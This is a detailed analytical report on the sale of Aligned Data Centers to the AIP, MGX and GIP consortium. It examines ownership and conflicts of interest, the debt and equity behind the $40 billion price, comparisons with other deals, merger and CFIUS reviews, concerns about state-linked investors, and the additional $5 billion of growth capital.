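Fink is AIP's chairman, and Yahia, the chief executive of MGX, is its vice-chairman. AIP's chief executive, Will Brilliant, is also global head of digital infrastructure at GIP, according to BlackRock. BlackRock's people thus have senior positions at two of the three buyers, AIP and GIP. Fink told analysts in July 2026 that "we brought together AIP, GIP, and MGX" for the purchase. BlackRock probably has more influence over Aligned than anyone else, but these posts don't necessarily give it a majority of the votes.

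Investors in a private fund supply most of the money, but the manager normally decides what to buy, whom to appoint and when to sell. Suppose AIP owned 40% of Aligned and Temasek had supplied a tenth of AIP's equity. Temasek's indirect share of Aligned would be 4%, possibly with no vote on how the company is run. A smaller investor could have more power if it had negotiated a board seat or a veto. AIP had an "initial closing", a term ordinary private funds use, so it may well work this way, but its legal agreements are not public.

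The buyers have promised that Aligned will keep its "operational independence" (Aligned Data Centers), but they did not define the term. It usually means that managers run the business day to day, choosing sites and negotiating leases within a budget the owners approve. Keeping Schaap and the existing team makes the promise more believable, but it does not bind the owners, who can still replace the managers.

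### When an owner is also a customer

Yahia said that Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia "bring the technology expertise and the offtake", and called them strategic partners because they use the infrastructure themselves. "Offtake" is a term from energy and mining for a customer's commitment to buy what a project will produce. For a data centre, it means demand for the space.

This is an advantage for the other investors, because empty buildings are one of the main dangers for a landlord, and a partner ready to rent makes it easier to borrow and build. But Yahia did not say that any of the three had signed a lease as part of the deal. His claim that Aligned serves every hyperscaler makes Microsoft a probable tenant, but it does not cover xAI.

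A tenant with a small stake gains far more from a low rent than it loses as an owner. If Microsoft indirectly owned 5% of Aligned and rented 100 MW at $10 per kilowatt a month below the market price, it would save $12 million a year. Its share of Aligned's lost income would be $600,000, and the other owners would bear the remaining $11.4 million.

When power is scarce, getting a building a year before a competitor could be a more valuable favour than a discount. Information about other tenants' plans could also be valuable. A hyperscaler that wants to expand has to tell its landlord where, when and by how many megawatts, often years ahead, and Amazon or Google would not want Microsoft to see those plans. Owners normally keep tenants' information from anyone with a competing interest and exclude that person from votes on leases. Neither AIP nor Aligned has published rules for doing this.

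Nvidia's conflict is different because Aligned's tenants buy the chips, not Aligned. Nvidia could still use its role as technical adviser to favour buildings designed around its own hardware, which might suit tenants with other chips less well. It also benefits from more construction than a landlord should want. If too many data centres open at once, rents fall for years, but Nvidia has already sold the chips for them.

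There are good reasons to doubt that the partners will get special treatment. AIP described itself in March 2025 as an "open-architecture platform" that works with a range of partners "on a non-exclusive basis". Aligned appears to get most of its business from hyperscalers, and favoring one would risk driving the others away. BlackRock also has a legal duty to act in its clients' interests, and cheap leases for Microsoft would cost those clients money. The risk of losing other hyperscalers' business is the most convincing reason. "Non-exclusive" means only that AIP and its partners are free to work with others, so AIP could still give Microsoft the first choice of every new site.

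A lease with Microsoft or xAI would not be evidence of favouritism by itself, since both need a lot of space and Aligned's business is renting it out. More telling evidence would include:

- A rent clearly below what other tenants pay for similar space in the same market, signed at about the same time. Comparing old and new leases would mislead, because rents have risen so much.
- A right for AIP's members to reserve new capacity before Aligned offers it to anyone else.
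- A marked rise in the partners' share of new leases after July 2026, especially if competing hyperscalers had wanted the same sites.
- Design rules that make a building costly to use with chips other than Nvidia's, without a good engineering reason.

Some of this could become public through lenders, who examine leases closely, or through a listed tenant's financial reports if it has to disclose dealings with a company it partly owns. But rating agencies often don't name tenants, and Aligned has never published its tenant mix from before the sale, so outsiders would have difficulty telling whether the new owners had changed it.

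## What does the $40 billion measure, who paid it, and is it a record?

The $40 billion is the value of Aligned's whole business, including its debts, and the buyers probably put in a little over half of it themselves. Infrastructure Investor's *Macquarie exits Aligned Data Centers in $40bn sale to GIP consortium* (2025) reports that AIP, GIP and MGX "wrote a $21bn equity cheque". If that figure is right, the other $19 billion or so is debt and other claims on the business. Neither side has confirmed it, and Murdoch (2025) reported for Reuters in *Macquarie confident in AI, data centre future after US$40 billion Aligned sale* that Macquarie gave no breakdown of debt and equity. Every calculation below that starts from $21 billion therefore relies on one trade publication's figure.

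Even if the $21 billion figure is correct, it does not show how much the sellers received, because that also depends on how much Aligned owed before the sale. If Aligned already owed the full $19 billion and the buyers left those loans in place, the sellers would get $21 billion. If Aligned owed only $12 billion and the buyers borrowed another $7 billion to help pay for the purchase, the sellers would get $28 billion, although the enterprise value and the buyers' equity contribution would be the same.

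### How Aligned had borrowed

Aligned has announced a lot of financing since 2020. The table draws on its own statements, mainly Aligned Data Centers' *Aligned Sets Record for Largest-Ever Inaugural Data Center Securitization* (2021) and Aligned Data Centers (2025). It also uses King & Spalding (2024) for the notes of early 2024 and CommercialSearch for the Blackstone loan.

| Date | Financing | Amount | Security or purpose |
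|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020, enlarged July 2021 | Sustainability-linked credit facility | $1.25 billion | Secured loan to the company |
| August 2021 | Securitised notes | $1.35 billion | Data centres and their rents |
| August 2021 | Another sustainability-linked loan | $375 million | Expansion |
| May 2023 | Acquisition loan | $1.225 billion | Purchase of ODATA |
| Early 2024 | Securitised notes | $600 million | Data-centre revenue |
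| March 2024 | Loan from Blackstone's credit business | $600 million | A campus near Salt Lake City |
| January 2025 | New equity | over $5 billion | None, since owners are repaid last |
| January 2025 | Debt commitments | over $7 billion | Expansion |
| March 2026 | Revolving credit facility | $2.58 billion | Six data centres in Dallas, Phoenix and Northern Virginia |
| 28 July 2026 | Securitised notes | $1.183 billion | Four campuses and their rents |

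Aligned described its January 2025 round as a capital raise of more than $12 billion, but it did not receive $12 billion that day. The equity was "primary", meaning investors bought new shares and the money went to the company instead of to existing owners. The $7 billion consisted of promises to lend, which a developer usually draws on as construction advances. The developer owes nothing on any part it has not drawn.

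A sustainability-linked loan is an ordinary loan whose interest rate moves slightly with the borrower's environmental results. One of Aligned's targets was to match all its annual energy use with zero-carbon renewable energy by 2024. If Aligned stops paying, the lenders can claim the assets it has pledged, whether or not it has met its targets. If all goes well, Aligned pays interest during the loan and repays the principal at the end, often with a new loan.

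The Blackstone loan is for developing a single campus. Lenders normally release this kind of loan in stages, after checking that the developer has finished the work it has already billed for. An unfinished building produces no rent, so the lender depends on Aligned to complete it. The developer usually repays the loan by taking out a longer-term one once a tenant has moved in.

The revolving facility of March 2026 funds buildings at a slightly later stage. Aligned's chief financial officer, Meghan Baivier, told CommercialSearch that it is meant for projects "more advanced in both leasing and capital expenditure", and that Aligned can add to or remove from the six properties backing it. Aligned can borrow, repay and borrow again up to the $2.58 billion limit for three years, with two possible one-year extensions. The lenders are insurers, pension funds and other institutions, including the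 asset manager PGIM. Milbank (2026), which advised the lenders, says the facility is designed to get an investment-grade rating from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators. US insurers have to hold less capital against investments with such a rating, so they can lend at lower rates.

Securitisation suits finished buildings. The landlord moves data centres and their leases into a separate subsidiary, which sells notes to investors. The subsidiary collects the tenants' rent, pays running costs and then the noteholders, and passes the rest to the landlord. Aligned divided its first issue in 2021 into $1.05 billion of notes rated A-, $150 million rated BBB, and another $150 million rated A- that it could draw as needed. Holders of the lower-rated notes normally get paid after the others and earn more interest in return.

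Aligned announced the latest securitisation on 28 July 2026, a week after the sale closed. Demand was strong enough for it to raise the total from a planned $905 million to $1.183 billion. The notes have an "anticipated repayment date" after five years. Missing that date is usually not a default, but the interest rate goes up and rent that would have gone to the landlord goes towards repaying the notes. Aligned intended to use the money for new construction, a reserve account and refinancing debts that were coming due, so its total borrowing rose by less than the amount it raised.

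The borrowing in the table adds up to over $16 billion, but this is weak evidence that it accounts for the missing $19 billion. Several of these loans can finance the same building in turn, each repaying the one before, and a facility's limit is not the amount owed. KBRA describes the same turnover at DataBank, another data centre landlord, which expected to repay several of its 2021 notes when it sold new ones in 2026. A total based on DataBank's announcements would include both the new notes and the ones they repaid.

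Macquarie Asset Management has come closest to disclosing a total. In an account of its years as Aligned's owner, it wrote that Aligned had increased its sustainability-linked loans to more than $8 billion and issued more than $2 billion in green securitised notes. Together these come to more than $10 billion, but the figures again don't show how much Aligned had drawn or already repaid.

### What could make up the rest

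If Aligned's debt was about $10 billion in October 2025, about $9 billion of the $19 billion has no public explanation, though several explanations are possible.

Macquarie's total may leave out loans without environmental targets. The ODATA and Blackstone loans might be among these, but they total only $1.8 billion. The revolving facility cannot explain a split reported in October 2025, because Aligned signed it five months later. Enterprise value can also include other investors' stakes in parts of the business, such as the minority holding that SDC Capital Partners was to take in ODATA. That holding is unlikely to be worth several billion dollars, given that Aligned borrowed only $1.225 billion towards the whole purchase of ODATA.

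New debt for the purchase itself could fill the gap more easily. Buyers of infrastructure companies often borrow part of the price, and AIP was set up to use borrowed money. The closing announcements mention no acquisition loan, but the parties did not have to publicise one.

The remaining possibility is that the $40 billion includes construction that Aligned had planned but not yet paid for. The headline price of Macquarie's previous big data-centre sale included such spending. In 2024 Macquarie sold AirTrunk, an operator in the Asia-Pacific region, at a value of A$24 billion (US$16 billion) "including debt and planned capital expenditure". Suppose a company is worth $10 billion today and has committed to $6 billion of new buildings. Adding the two gives a headline price of $16 billion, but the former owners receive none of the $6 billion, which goes to contractors and equipment suppliers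 over the following years.

Macquarie mentioned the AirTrunk price in the same October 2025 announcement as the Aligned sale, but it attached the phrase about capital expenditure only to AirTrunk and called Aligned's $40 billion an enterprise value. The buyers also presented their later $5 billion for expansion as additional money. Both facts suggest that the $40 billion excludes planned construction. This is probably the better reading, but the unexplained $9 billion leaves some doubt, because "enterprise value" has no fixed legal definition and deal-makers have some freedom in what they include.

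The parties gave the same figure, about $40 billion, in October 2025 and July 2026, although Aligned had in the meantime added 1.4 GW to its operational and planned capacity and arranged a new credit facility. The July figure is therefore most likely the price agreed at signing, repeated at closing. Contracts of this kind often adjust the final payment for money the seller has spent on construction since signing, so the amount paid in July may have differed from $21 billion.

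If the $21 billion equity figure is right, the purchase used about 90 cents of debt and other claims for every dollar of equity, compared with $2.33 in AIP's overall plan. The buyers may have wanted a lower ratio because Aligned still has a lot to build, and lenders are more willing to finance construction when the owners have more of their own money at risk.

### Who paid, and who was paid

AIP, MGX and GIP have not disclosed how they divided the $21 billion. AIP had raised $12.5 billion by January 2026, so even if it spent all of that on Aligned, at least $8.5 billion had to come from MGX, GIP's other clients, co-investors, or money AIP raised later. S&P Global's *Private equity investment surge sends US data center deals to 5-year high* (2026) lists eight investors in the deal, including Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. The list combines direct buyers with members of AIP, so it doesn't show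 that all eight paid for part of Aligned.

The sellers' identities are also less clear than the announcements suggest. The buyers acquired all the equity from Macquarie's funds and their "co-invest partners". But Murdoch reported that the funds held about 50% of Aligned and the co-investors a further 20%, which leaves 30% unaccounted for. Aligned's managers may have owned some of that, and the rest may have belonged to large investors that bought in directly and were officially counted as partners.

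One of these was Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign investor, which became a minority owner in August 2023, according to Aligned Data Centers (2023). Mubadala also established MGX, as Bloomberg noted when the deal was signed. If Mubadala still held its stake in 2026, Abu Dhabi was on both sides of the sale. Because the buyers ended up with 100% of Aligned, Mubadala would have had to sell for cash or exchange its shares for an interest in the new ownership. With an exchange, the buyers would have needed less cash, and part of the $40 billion would not actually have been paid. Either way, Mubadala had two years of inside knowledge of Aligned, and MGX may have known more about the company than an outside bidder would.

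If the sellers shared $21 billion in proportion to their holdings, Macquarie's funds received about $10.5 billion, the co-investors $4.2 billion and the other sellers $6.3 billion.

Macquarie has not disclosed the return its funds earned. Murdoch reported that the sale was the largest private equity exit by Macquarie's asset management arm, but a large exit can still bring a mediocre return if the owners put in a lot of money. Macquarie's performance fees are better evidence, because a fund manager usually collects them only after its investors have earned an agreed minimum, and then takes a share of the profit above it.

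Macquarie began booking performance fees from its Aligned investment before the sale was signed. In November 2025 its finance chief, Alex Harvey, told analysts that it had booked fees from Aligned's co-investors in the half-year to September, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of the call. Harvey expected more from Macquarie Infrastructure Partners IV, which first invested in Aligned in 2018, and later from that fund's successor, which invested in 2020. Macquarie's *2026 Full Year Results Presentation* (2026) shows that the asset management arm's performance fees rose by A$544 million to A$1.38 billion in the year to March 2026. That total includes fees from Aligned's co-investors and Infrastructure Partners IV, but also from an Asian fund that had sold other assets, and Macquarie did not report Aligned's share separately.

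The fees make it very likely that Aligned was a profitable investment, but they do not show how profitable. A rough calculation from the published sums could be badly misleading. Comparing $21 billion with the more than $5 billion of new equity that Macquarie arranged for Aligned over eight years would give a fourfold gain, but would leave out what the funds paid for their original stakes. Aligned also raised more than $5 billion of new equity in January 2025 alone, which suggests that nearly all of the eight-year total arrived then, nine months before the sale was signed. An investor from 2018 probably did far better than one from January 2025, who would have paid a price that already reflected the AI boom.

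Macquarie probably did not sell Aligned because it thought prices had peaked. A week before the sale, it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in two data centres that Applied Digital was developing, so it was putting new money into the industry while taking profits on a large, mature holding. Ben Way, who heads Macquarie Asset Management, also rejected the idea of a peak. He told Murdoch that Macquarie does not own businesses forever and that "we're only just at the beginning", though he had a reason to say so whatever Macquarie believed.

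### What a megawatt cost

People in the industry often compare prices per megawatt, but Aligned's figure is easy to misread. At signing, when Aligned had 5,000 MW, $40 billion came to $8 million per megawatt. Nine months later, Aligned had 6,400 MW, and the same $40 billion came to $6.25 million per megawatt. The figure fell by 22% only because Aligned had increased its total megawatts.

Neither number is a price for finished capacity, because the capacity used in both calculations includes buildings that do not exist yet. The buyers will have to pay for those buildings on top of the $40 billion, unless the price already includes some of the construction. The table compares Aligned's two figures with some better measures of what a working megawatt costs or is worth.

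| Measure | $ million per MW |
|---|---|
| Aligned at closing, running and planned | 6.25 |
| Aligned at signing, running and planned | 8.0 |
| Debt on 12 finished QTS data centres | at least 6.6 |
| Debt to build a campus in Michigan | 14.4 |
| Estimated value of a finished megawatt on an older, cheaper lease | about 12 |
| Estimated value of a finished megawatt at 2025 rents | 17–26 |

The Michigan figure is the closest to a current building cost. In May 2026, KBRA (2026) rated $14 billion of notes that will finance a 974 MW campus in Washtenaw County, leased in full to Oracle. That is about $14.4 million per megawatt. The building work would cost slightly less than this if the notes also cover interest during construction, and the full cost would be higher if the developers, Related Digital and Blackstone, are adding their own equity. Either way, completing a planned megawatt can cost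 more than twice what Aligned's buyers paid for an average one.

QTS's borrowing gives a lower bound on the value of finished data centres. In July 2026, QTS and its owner, Blackstone, were borrowing $3.25 billion against 12 leased data centres with a combined 493.5 MW, according to KBRA. That is $6.6 million per megawatt, and the total debt may be higher, since seven of the 12 were already in the borrowing structure and may carry older debt. Lenders rarely advance the full value of a property, but this loan was still larger per megawatt than the average price of Aligned's megawatts at closing.

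A sale of working data centres offers a way to estimate the full value. In November 2026 BXDC, a property trust run by Blackstone, agreed to buy 75% of 13 data centres from Amazon's cloud business (Dina, 2026, *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres*). Amazon is renting the buildings back. *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts the cap rate, which is a building's yearly income after running costs divided by its value, at 7%. At that rate, a building that earns $7 million a year after running costs is worth $100 million.

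Tenants on net leases pay most of the running costs, so their rent is close to the income used to calculate a cap rate. The CRE Finance Council's range of $100–150 per kilowatt a month comes to $1.2–1.8 million per megawatt a year. Dividing that by a 7% cap rate gives a value of $17–26 million per megawatt. By the same method, the 80 MW data centre that brings in $65 million a year, possibly on an older lease, would be worth about $12 million per megawatt.

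These estimates are rough. Amazon has guaranteed the rent on its 13 buildings for 12 years, and a buyer would want a higher yield from a weaker tenant. At a 9% yield, the upper range would fall to $13–20 million. Even so, a finished and leased megawatt seems to be worth roughly two to four times the $6.25 million average for Aligned. The gap mostly reflects how much of Aligned's portfolio is unbuilt, so it does not make the company a bargain.

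The price of the unfinished and planned capacity depends on how much capacity is already running, which Aligned has not disclosed. If a running megawatt is worth $15 million and 1 GW is running, that accounts for $15 billion of the price. The buyers then paid the other $25 billion for 5.4 GW of unfinished and planned capacity, or about $4.6 million per megawatt. If 2 GW is running, they paid only $10 billion for the other 4.4 GW, or about $2.3 million per megawatt. The lower price would be much easier to justify. The higher one would be a lot to pay for land and plans, though some of those sites are half-built and others may have signed tenants.

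Even two unbuilt megawatts can differ greatly in value. One may have a signed lease and a utility's firm promise of power by next year, while the other may have only land and a place in the queue for a grid connection. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Not All Megawatts Are Created Equal". An average over 6.4 GW hides these differences.

### Is it the largest deal ever?

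The deal was by far the largest purchase of a data-centre company on record when it closed. Macquarie Asset Management claimed the record in October 2025, specifying in a footnote that it was measuring by enterprise value. The Next Web repeated the claim when the deal closed. The table compares Aligned with the other big purchases of data-centre companies in recent years. The buyers of CyrusOne and Switch announced the values shown for those two companies.

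| Company | Agreed | Main buyers | Value | What the value covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2025 | AIP, MGX, GIP | about $40 billion | Equity and debt; planned construction unclear |
| AirTrunk | 2024 | Group led by Blackstone | about $16 billion | Equity, debt and planned construction |
| CyrusOne | 2021 | KKR and GIP | about $15 billion | Equity and debt |
| Switch | 2022 | DigitalBridge and IFM | about $11 billion | Equity and debt |
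| QTS | 2021 | Blackstone | about $10 billion | Equity and debt |

Aligned still ranks first despite the uncertainty about what the $40 billion includes. It would fall below AirTrunk only if planned construction made up more than $24 billion of that figure, and excluding planned construction would lower AirTrunk's value too. The reported equity contribution alone, $21 billion, is larger than AirTrunk's entire value.

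The record is less certain after July 2026 because deals have continued. BXDC's $5 billion purchase from Amazon does not break it, since it is an eighth of the size of the Aligned deal. The purchase also shows that a deal's headline value can be much larger than what the buyer pays. Mortgages cover half of the $5 billion, and Amazon keeps a quarter of the ownership, so BXDC pays 75% of the remaining $2.5 billion, or about $1.9 billion.

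The companies involved in the Aligned deal have made different claims about its size. Ahmed Yahia of MGX told Essaid in October 2025 that it was "the largest private equity digital infrastructure transaction on record". The sellers' lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025), called it the "Largest-Ever Global Data Center Transaction". In the joint announcement at closing, Aligned Data Centers and the buyers said only that it was "one of the largest private investments made to date in digital infrastructure".

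The change is most visible in the lawyers' own publicity. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers* (2026) dropped "largest-ever" and used the same "one of the largest" wording as the buyers. Macquarie (2026) announced the closing without a price or any claim to a record. A simple explanation for the softer wording is that "private investments in digital infrastructure" is a much broader category, which includes mobile phone towers, fibre networks and money that investors spend on building data centres instead of buying them. Essaid was already calling the deal "one of the largest private infrastructure deals" in the digital and AI sectors on the day it was signed, in the same article as Yahia's bolder claim, so the wording doesn't show that a bigger deal had since overtaken Aligned.

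Larger sums go into construction. Murdoch cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that major technology companies would spend $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, ten times Aligned's value. Blackstone bought QTS for $10 billion in 2021 and then kept building. By April 2026, according to S&P Global, Blackstone's chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, valued the firm's data centres worldwide at more than $150 billion, including those under construction, with another $160 billion in prospect. Aligned's buyers presumably hope for similar growth.

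The purchase of Aligned also differs from a construction project because it did not itself add any data-centre capacity. Most of what the buyers paid went to Aligned's previous owners, who can reinvest it in new projects, as Macquarie has been doing with Applied Digital. The $14 billion for the Michigan campus, by contrast, will pay for buildings and equipment and should add 974 MW to the country's data-centre capacity.

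Investment statistics often combine the two, and one purchase as large as Aligned's can distort them. S&P Global counted $45.7 billion of private equity investment in US data centres in 2025, the most in at least five years. Aligned made up $40 billion of that and all the other deals $5.7 billion, although the buyers did not complete the Aligned purchase until July 2026.

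## Which approvals did the deal need, and why did it close late?

When the buyers signed in October 2025, they expected to get regulators' approval and close in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). The sale closed on 21 July, and none of the parties has publicly explained the delay. Neither Aligned Data Centers' closing announcement nor The Next Web's closing-day report names a regulator or gives a reason for the date.

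The deal closed three weeks after the original forecast date, a small delay for a sale that took nine months. The public record doesn't show why it closed late, but a few explanations are unlikely because some approvals came months earlier.

| Review | Legal test | Usual timetable | Public record for this deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | May the deal substantially lessen competition? | 30 days, longer if the agencies demand more evidence | Cleared 17 December 2025 |
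| CFIUS, the US review of foreign investment | Does the foreign investment threaten national security? | 45 days, then up to 45 more, then 15 for the president | None, since filings are confidential |
| Brazil | Would it remove much of a market's competition, or create or strengthen a dominant position? | 15 days on average for simple cases in 2025, 118 for others | Approval reported 13 January 2026 |
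| Mexico | Would it reduce or obstruct competition? | About 30 working days under a 2025 law | None known |
| Chile | Would it substantially reduce competition? | 30 working days, up to 90 more for hard cases | None known |
| European Union | Would it significantly impede competition? | 25 working days for simple cases | None known, and perhaps none needed |

### Merger reviews in the US and abroad

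The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires buyers of large companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before closing. Buyers must then normally wait 30 days, though the agencies can end the wait early if they think the deal is unlikely to harm competition, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Early Termination Notices*. If the agencies are worried about competition, they can demand more documents, which often adds months.

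US regulators ended the waiting period for the Aligned deal early. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) lists the purchase of Aligned Energy Holdings, L.P. by Mariana US Aggregator, L.P., dated 17 December 2025. Aligned Energy Holdings is the company that bought ODATA, according to The Latin American Lawyer's *Stocche Forbes advises Aligned on the acquisition of Odata*, and whose green bonds Sustainalytics reviewed. Mariana is almost certainly the consortium's vehicle, given the target and the date, although the notice does not link it to AIP, MGX or GIP.

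If the ordinary 30-day period applied, the buyers filed no earlier than mid-November, about a month after signing. They had to use a longer form that took effect in February 2025 and required many more documents. A Texas court struck down the form a year after it took effect, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), but the buyers had already filed by then. US merger clearance lasts for a year, so theirs was still valid in July.

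The agencies did have some overlap to consider, since GIP and KKR had completed their purchase of CyrusOne, another data-centre landlord, in March 2022, and MGX has a stake in Vantage. The agencies don't publish reasons for ending a wait early, so it is unclear how closely they looked at this. Early termination has also become common again. The agencies suspended it in February 2021 and restored it in February 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*. The notice that includes Aligned lists well over 100 other deals.

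Such notices name each side's ultimate parent, which is why Giovanni Ferrero appears as the buyer of the cereal company WK Kellogg. Under the merger rules, a partnership has a parent only if someone is entitled to at least half of its profits, or at least half of its assets if it dissolves. The notice lists Mariana under its own name, so probably no single investor was entitled to half of either when it filed.

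Because Aligned has a Latin American business, regulators there also had to review the deal. BNamericas' *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (2026) reported Brazil's approval on 13 January. The approval most likely came from Cade, the country's competition authority. In 2025, Cade approved 819 mergers without conditions and seven with negotiated conditions, and blocked none. Petronotícias' *O CADE APROVOU SEM RESTRIÇÕES A COMPRA DA MILLS* (2026), a report on another takeover, explains that a Cade approval becomes final 15 days after publication unless someone appeals or Cade's tribunal takes up the case. Brazil had therefore probably finished its review by early February, more than five months before the deal closed.

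The best evidence for the other countries is from earlier deals. Aligned's purchase of ODATA's Mexican business went to the telecoms regulator, IFT, on 18 January 2023. Aligned closed that purchase in May, so the Mexican review took about four months at most. Mexico has since moved merger review to a new competition commission, which would have handled any filing for the 2025 deal.

Chile's competition authority, the Fiscalía Nacional Económica, can approve deals faster. DigitalBridge, a digital infrastructure investor, notified the authority on 1 August 2022 that it was buying AMP Capital's infrastructure investment business, and had approval by 7 September, according to *Resolucion de aprobacion F323 2022* (2022).

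The deal may have needed a European filing even though Aligned has no European sites, because EU rules also look at the buyers' European sales. In March 2025, for example, the European Commission cleared Ares, Macquarie and Data Realty to take joint control of Prime Data Centers, an American company, under its simplified procedure, according to IEU Monitoring (2025). Whether Aligned's buyers had to file depends partly on whether two or more of them jointly control the company, which they have not disclosed.

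### Was there a national security review?

The deal probably needed a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, but nobody has confirmed one. If CFIUS finds a risk it cannot resolve with the parties, it can refer the deal to the president, who can block it or order the investor to sell.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It defines control broadly, so a minority owner who can veto important decisions may qualify as having control. CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in decisions or confidential technical information.

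Most filings are voluntary. The main exception for state investors applies when a state investor takes at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. Aligned may not count as a sensitive business, because the infrastructure list covers data centres at undersea cable landing stations but not data centres in general. MGX's share of the votes is also not public, so it is unclear whether the buyers had to file.

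They had good reason to file anyway, because CFIUS can investigate a deal years after it closes, and clearance normally protects the buyers from that. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-owned company, to sell a cryptocurrency mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. MineOne had bought the land in 2022 without notifying the committee. Few groups that include a buyer backed by a foreign state would take that risk with a $40 billion company.

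The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential. The parties could have announced a clearance but did not, and they have not disclosed whether the government set any conditions, which is weak evidence either way.

The dates don't show why the deal closed late. A CFIUS review and full investigation take 90 days, and parties who need longer can withdraw and file again, which restarts the clock. Two full rounds would fit between October and July, but so would a quick CFIUS clearance followed by a delay over something else, such as another country's approval or the financing.

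### Why state-linked owners worry people

Most of the concern is about Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the chairman of G42, the AI company that backs MGX. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the US House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, alleging that the company worked with firms tied to China's military. G42 denied the links and said it was removing Chinese hardware and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

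An Emirati owner might pass on what it learns about American computing, or its government might use the ownership as leverage in a dispute. These worries are weaker for Kuwait and Singapore, because both have close defence ties with the US and neither has a company like G42 behind its stake. Still, a state investor may have aims besides profit, and its government can ask it for information. Wren House, the Kuwaiti investor that Milbank advised, could learn more than an ordinary AIP investor if it negotiated its own board seat.

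How much this matters depends on what a landlord can access. Aligned controls its sites, the power and cooling equipment, and the software that runs them. A saboteur could turn off the cooling, which would force densely packed servers to shut down within minutes. A spy working in maintenance could get close to tenants' machines and network cables. Leasing records show where tenants are and where they plan to expand. A sudden load of tens of megawatts on the electricity meters might show that a tenant has started training a large model.

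The landlord normally can't reach the tenant's chips, data or models. Hyperscalers own their servers, keep them in locked areas with their own cameras, and encrypt data in storage and as it leaves the building. An AI model is a set of files on those servers, so owning the building doesn't give the landlord access to it. Where the tenant operates the site itself, the landlord's staff may rarely go inside.

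Sabotage and leaked tenancy records are therefore more realistic worries than stolen models. Physical access would help a skilled thief, but an investor in Abu Dhabi would first have to place someone on the staff of Aligned or a contractor. A foreign intelligence service could try that at any landlord, whoever owned it. Ownership matters more for the records, because directors can ask for them as part of their job.

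### The replies

The sale arguably changed less than it seems. Aligned's previous main owner was Australian, and Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign investor, had held a minority stake since 2023. BlackRock people run two of the three buyers, AIP and GIP. A foreign investor in an American-run fund generally falls outside CFIUS's rules if it has no control over the fund and no access to confidential technical information. Temasek's investment through AIP may well meet those conditions. MGX bought directly, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it unless its rights are very limited.

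Aligned Data Centers also kept its American management and Texas headquarters, and the closing announcement describes the company as "the backbone for U.S. technological leadership". The owners could replace the management or move the headquarters, so a national security agreement with the government would be a firmer safeguard. Such agreements can bar foreign investors from sites and tenant records, require a government-approved security officer, and bring in outside auditors. These measures would cover most of what a landlord can access. It is unclear whether Aligned has such an agreement.

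US policy has also become more welcoming. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster review process for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they limit their ties to America's adversaries. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In January 2026 MGX took 15% of the joint venture that runs TikTok in the US, which the parties set up to satisfy a national security law. Owning part of a building in Virginia that houses someone else's chips seems a smaller risk than letting G42 have its own advanced chips in Abu Dhabi. But these decisions only show what the government is willing to accept, and some members of Congress think it is too permissive.

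### The dispute over MGX's political ties

Part of that criticism concerns MGX's dealings with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by President Trump's family. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital dollar, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. The issuer of a digital dollar holds real dollars to back it and can keep the interest, which on $2 billion at 4% would be $80 million a year. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley called the arrangement a conflict of interest and a possible route for foreign influence. The White House replied that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there was no conflict.

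In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. This investment was separate from MGX's. Critics linked the purchase to the administration's later decision to let the Emirates buy advanced chips. World Liberty denied any connection and said that Trump had no part in the sale. Trump told reporters that he did not know about it and that his sons were handling the business.

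Although neither dispute was about Aligned, both matter here because the president has the final say on whether to block a deal and appoints the Treasury secretary, who chairs CFIUS. Someone who believes the critics would put less trust in a clearance from this administration, and the government can publish little to change their mind because CFIUS keeps its reasoning confidential.

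## How much capacity can the extra $5 billion add?

The $5 billion would build about 500 MW of capacity by itself, or nearly 1.7 GW if Aligned also borrows in the proportion AIP has planned. Both estimates assume a construction cost of $10 million per megawatt, excluding the tenants' chips. The opening date depends more on electricity and permits than on money.

### What the owners promised

When the deal closed, Aligned Data Centers announced that the consortium had committed "an additional $5 billion of growth capital" to expand the company and its "AI-ready capacity". The Real Deal, citing Bloomberg, reported that the money is mainly for adding capacity. BTW Media pointed out that the owners have not said which projects they will fund or when those projects could open. The owners also have not disclosed when they will provide the money or how much AIP, MGX and GIP will each contribute.

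Growth capital is usually equity, but owners can also provide it as loans. The best evidence that this money is equity comes from Ahmed Yahia of MGX, who told Essaid in October 2025 that the consortium would invest perhaps another $5 to $10 billion over the next five years and stressed that he meant "equity, not debt". The owners may have committed the low end of that range at closing and kept the option of adding another $5 billion. However, Yahia may not have been talking only about Aligned.

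"Committed" probably means that Aligned can ask for the money as projects need it, much as private funds call money from their own investors. If the owners paid in equal yearly installments over Yahia's five years, Aligned would get $1 billion a year, enough for 100 MW each year before any borrowing.

### From dollars to megawatts

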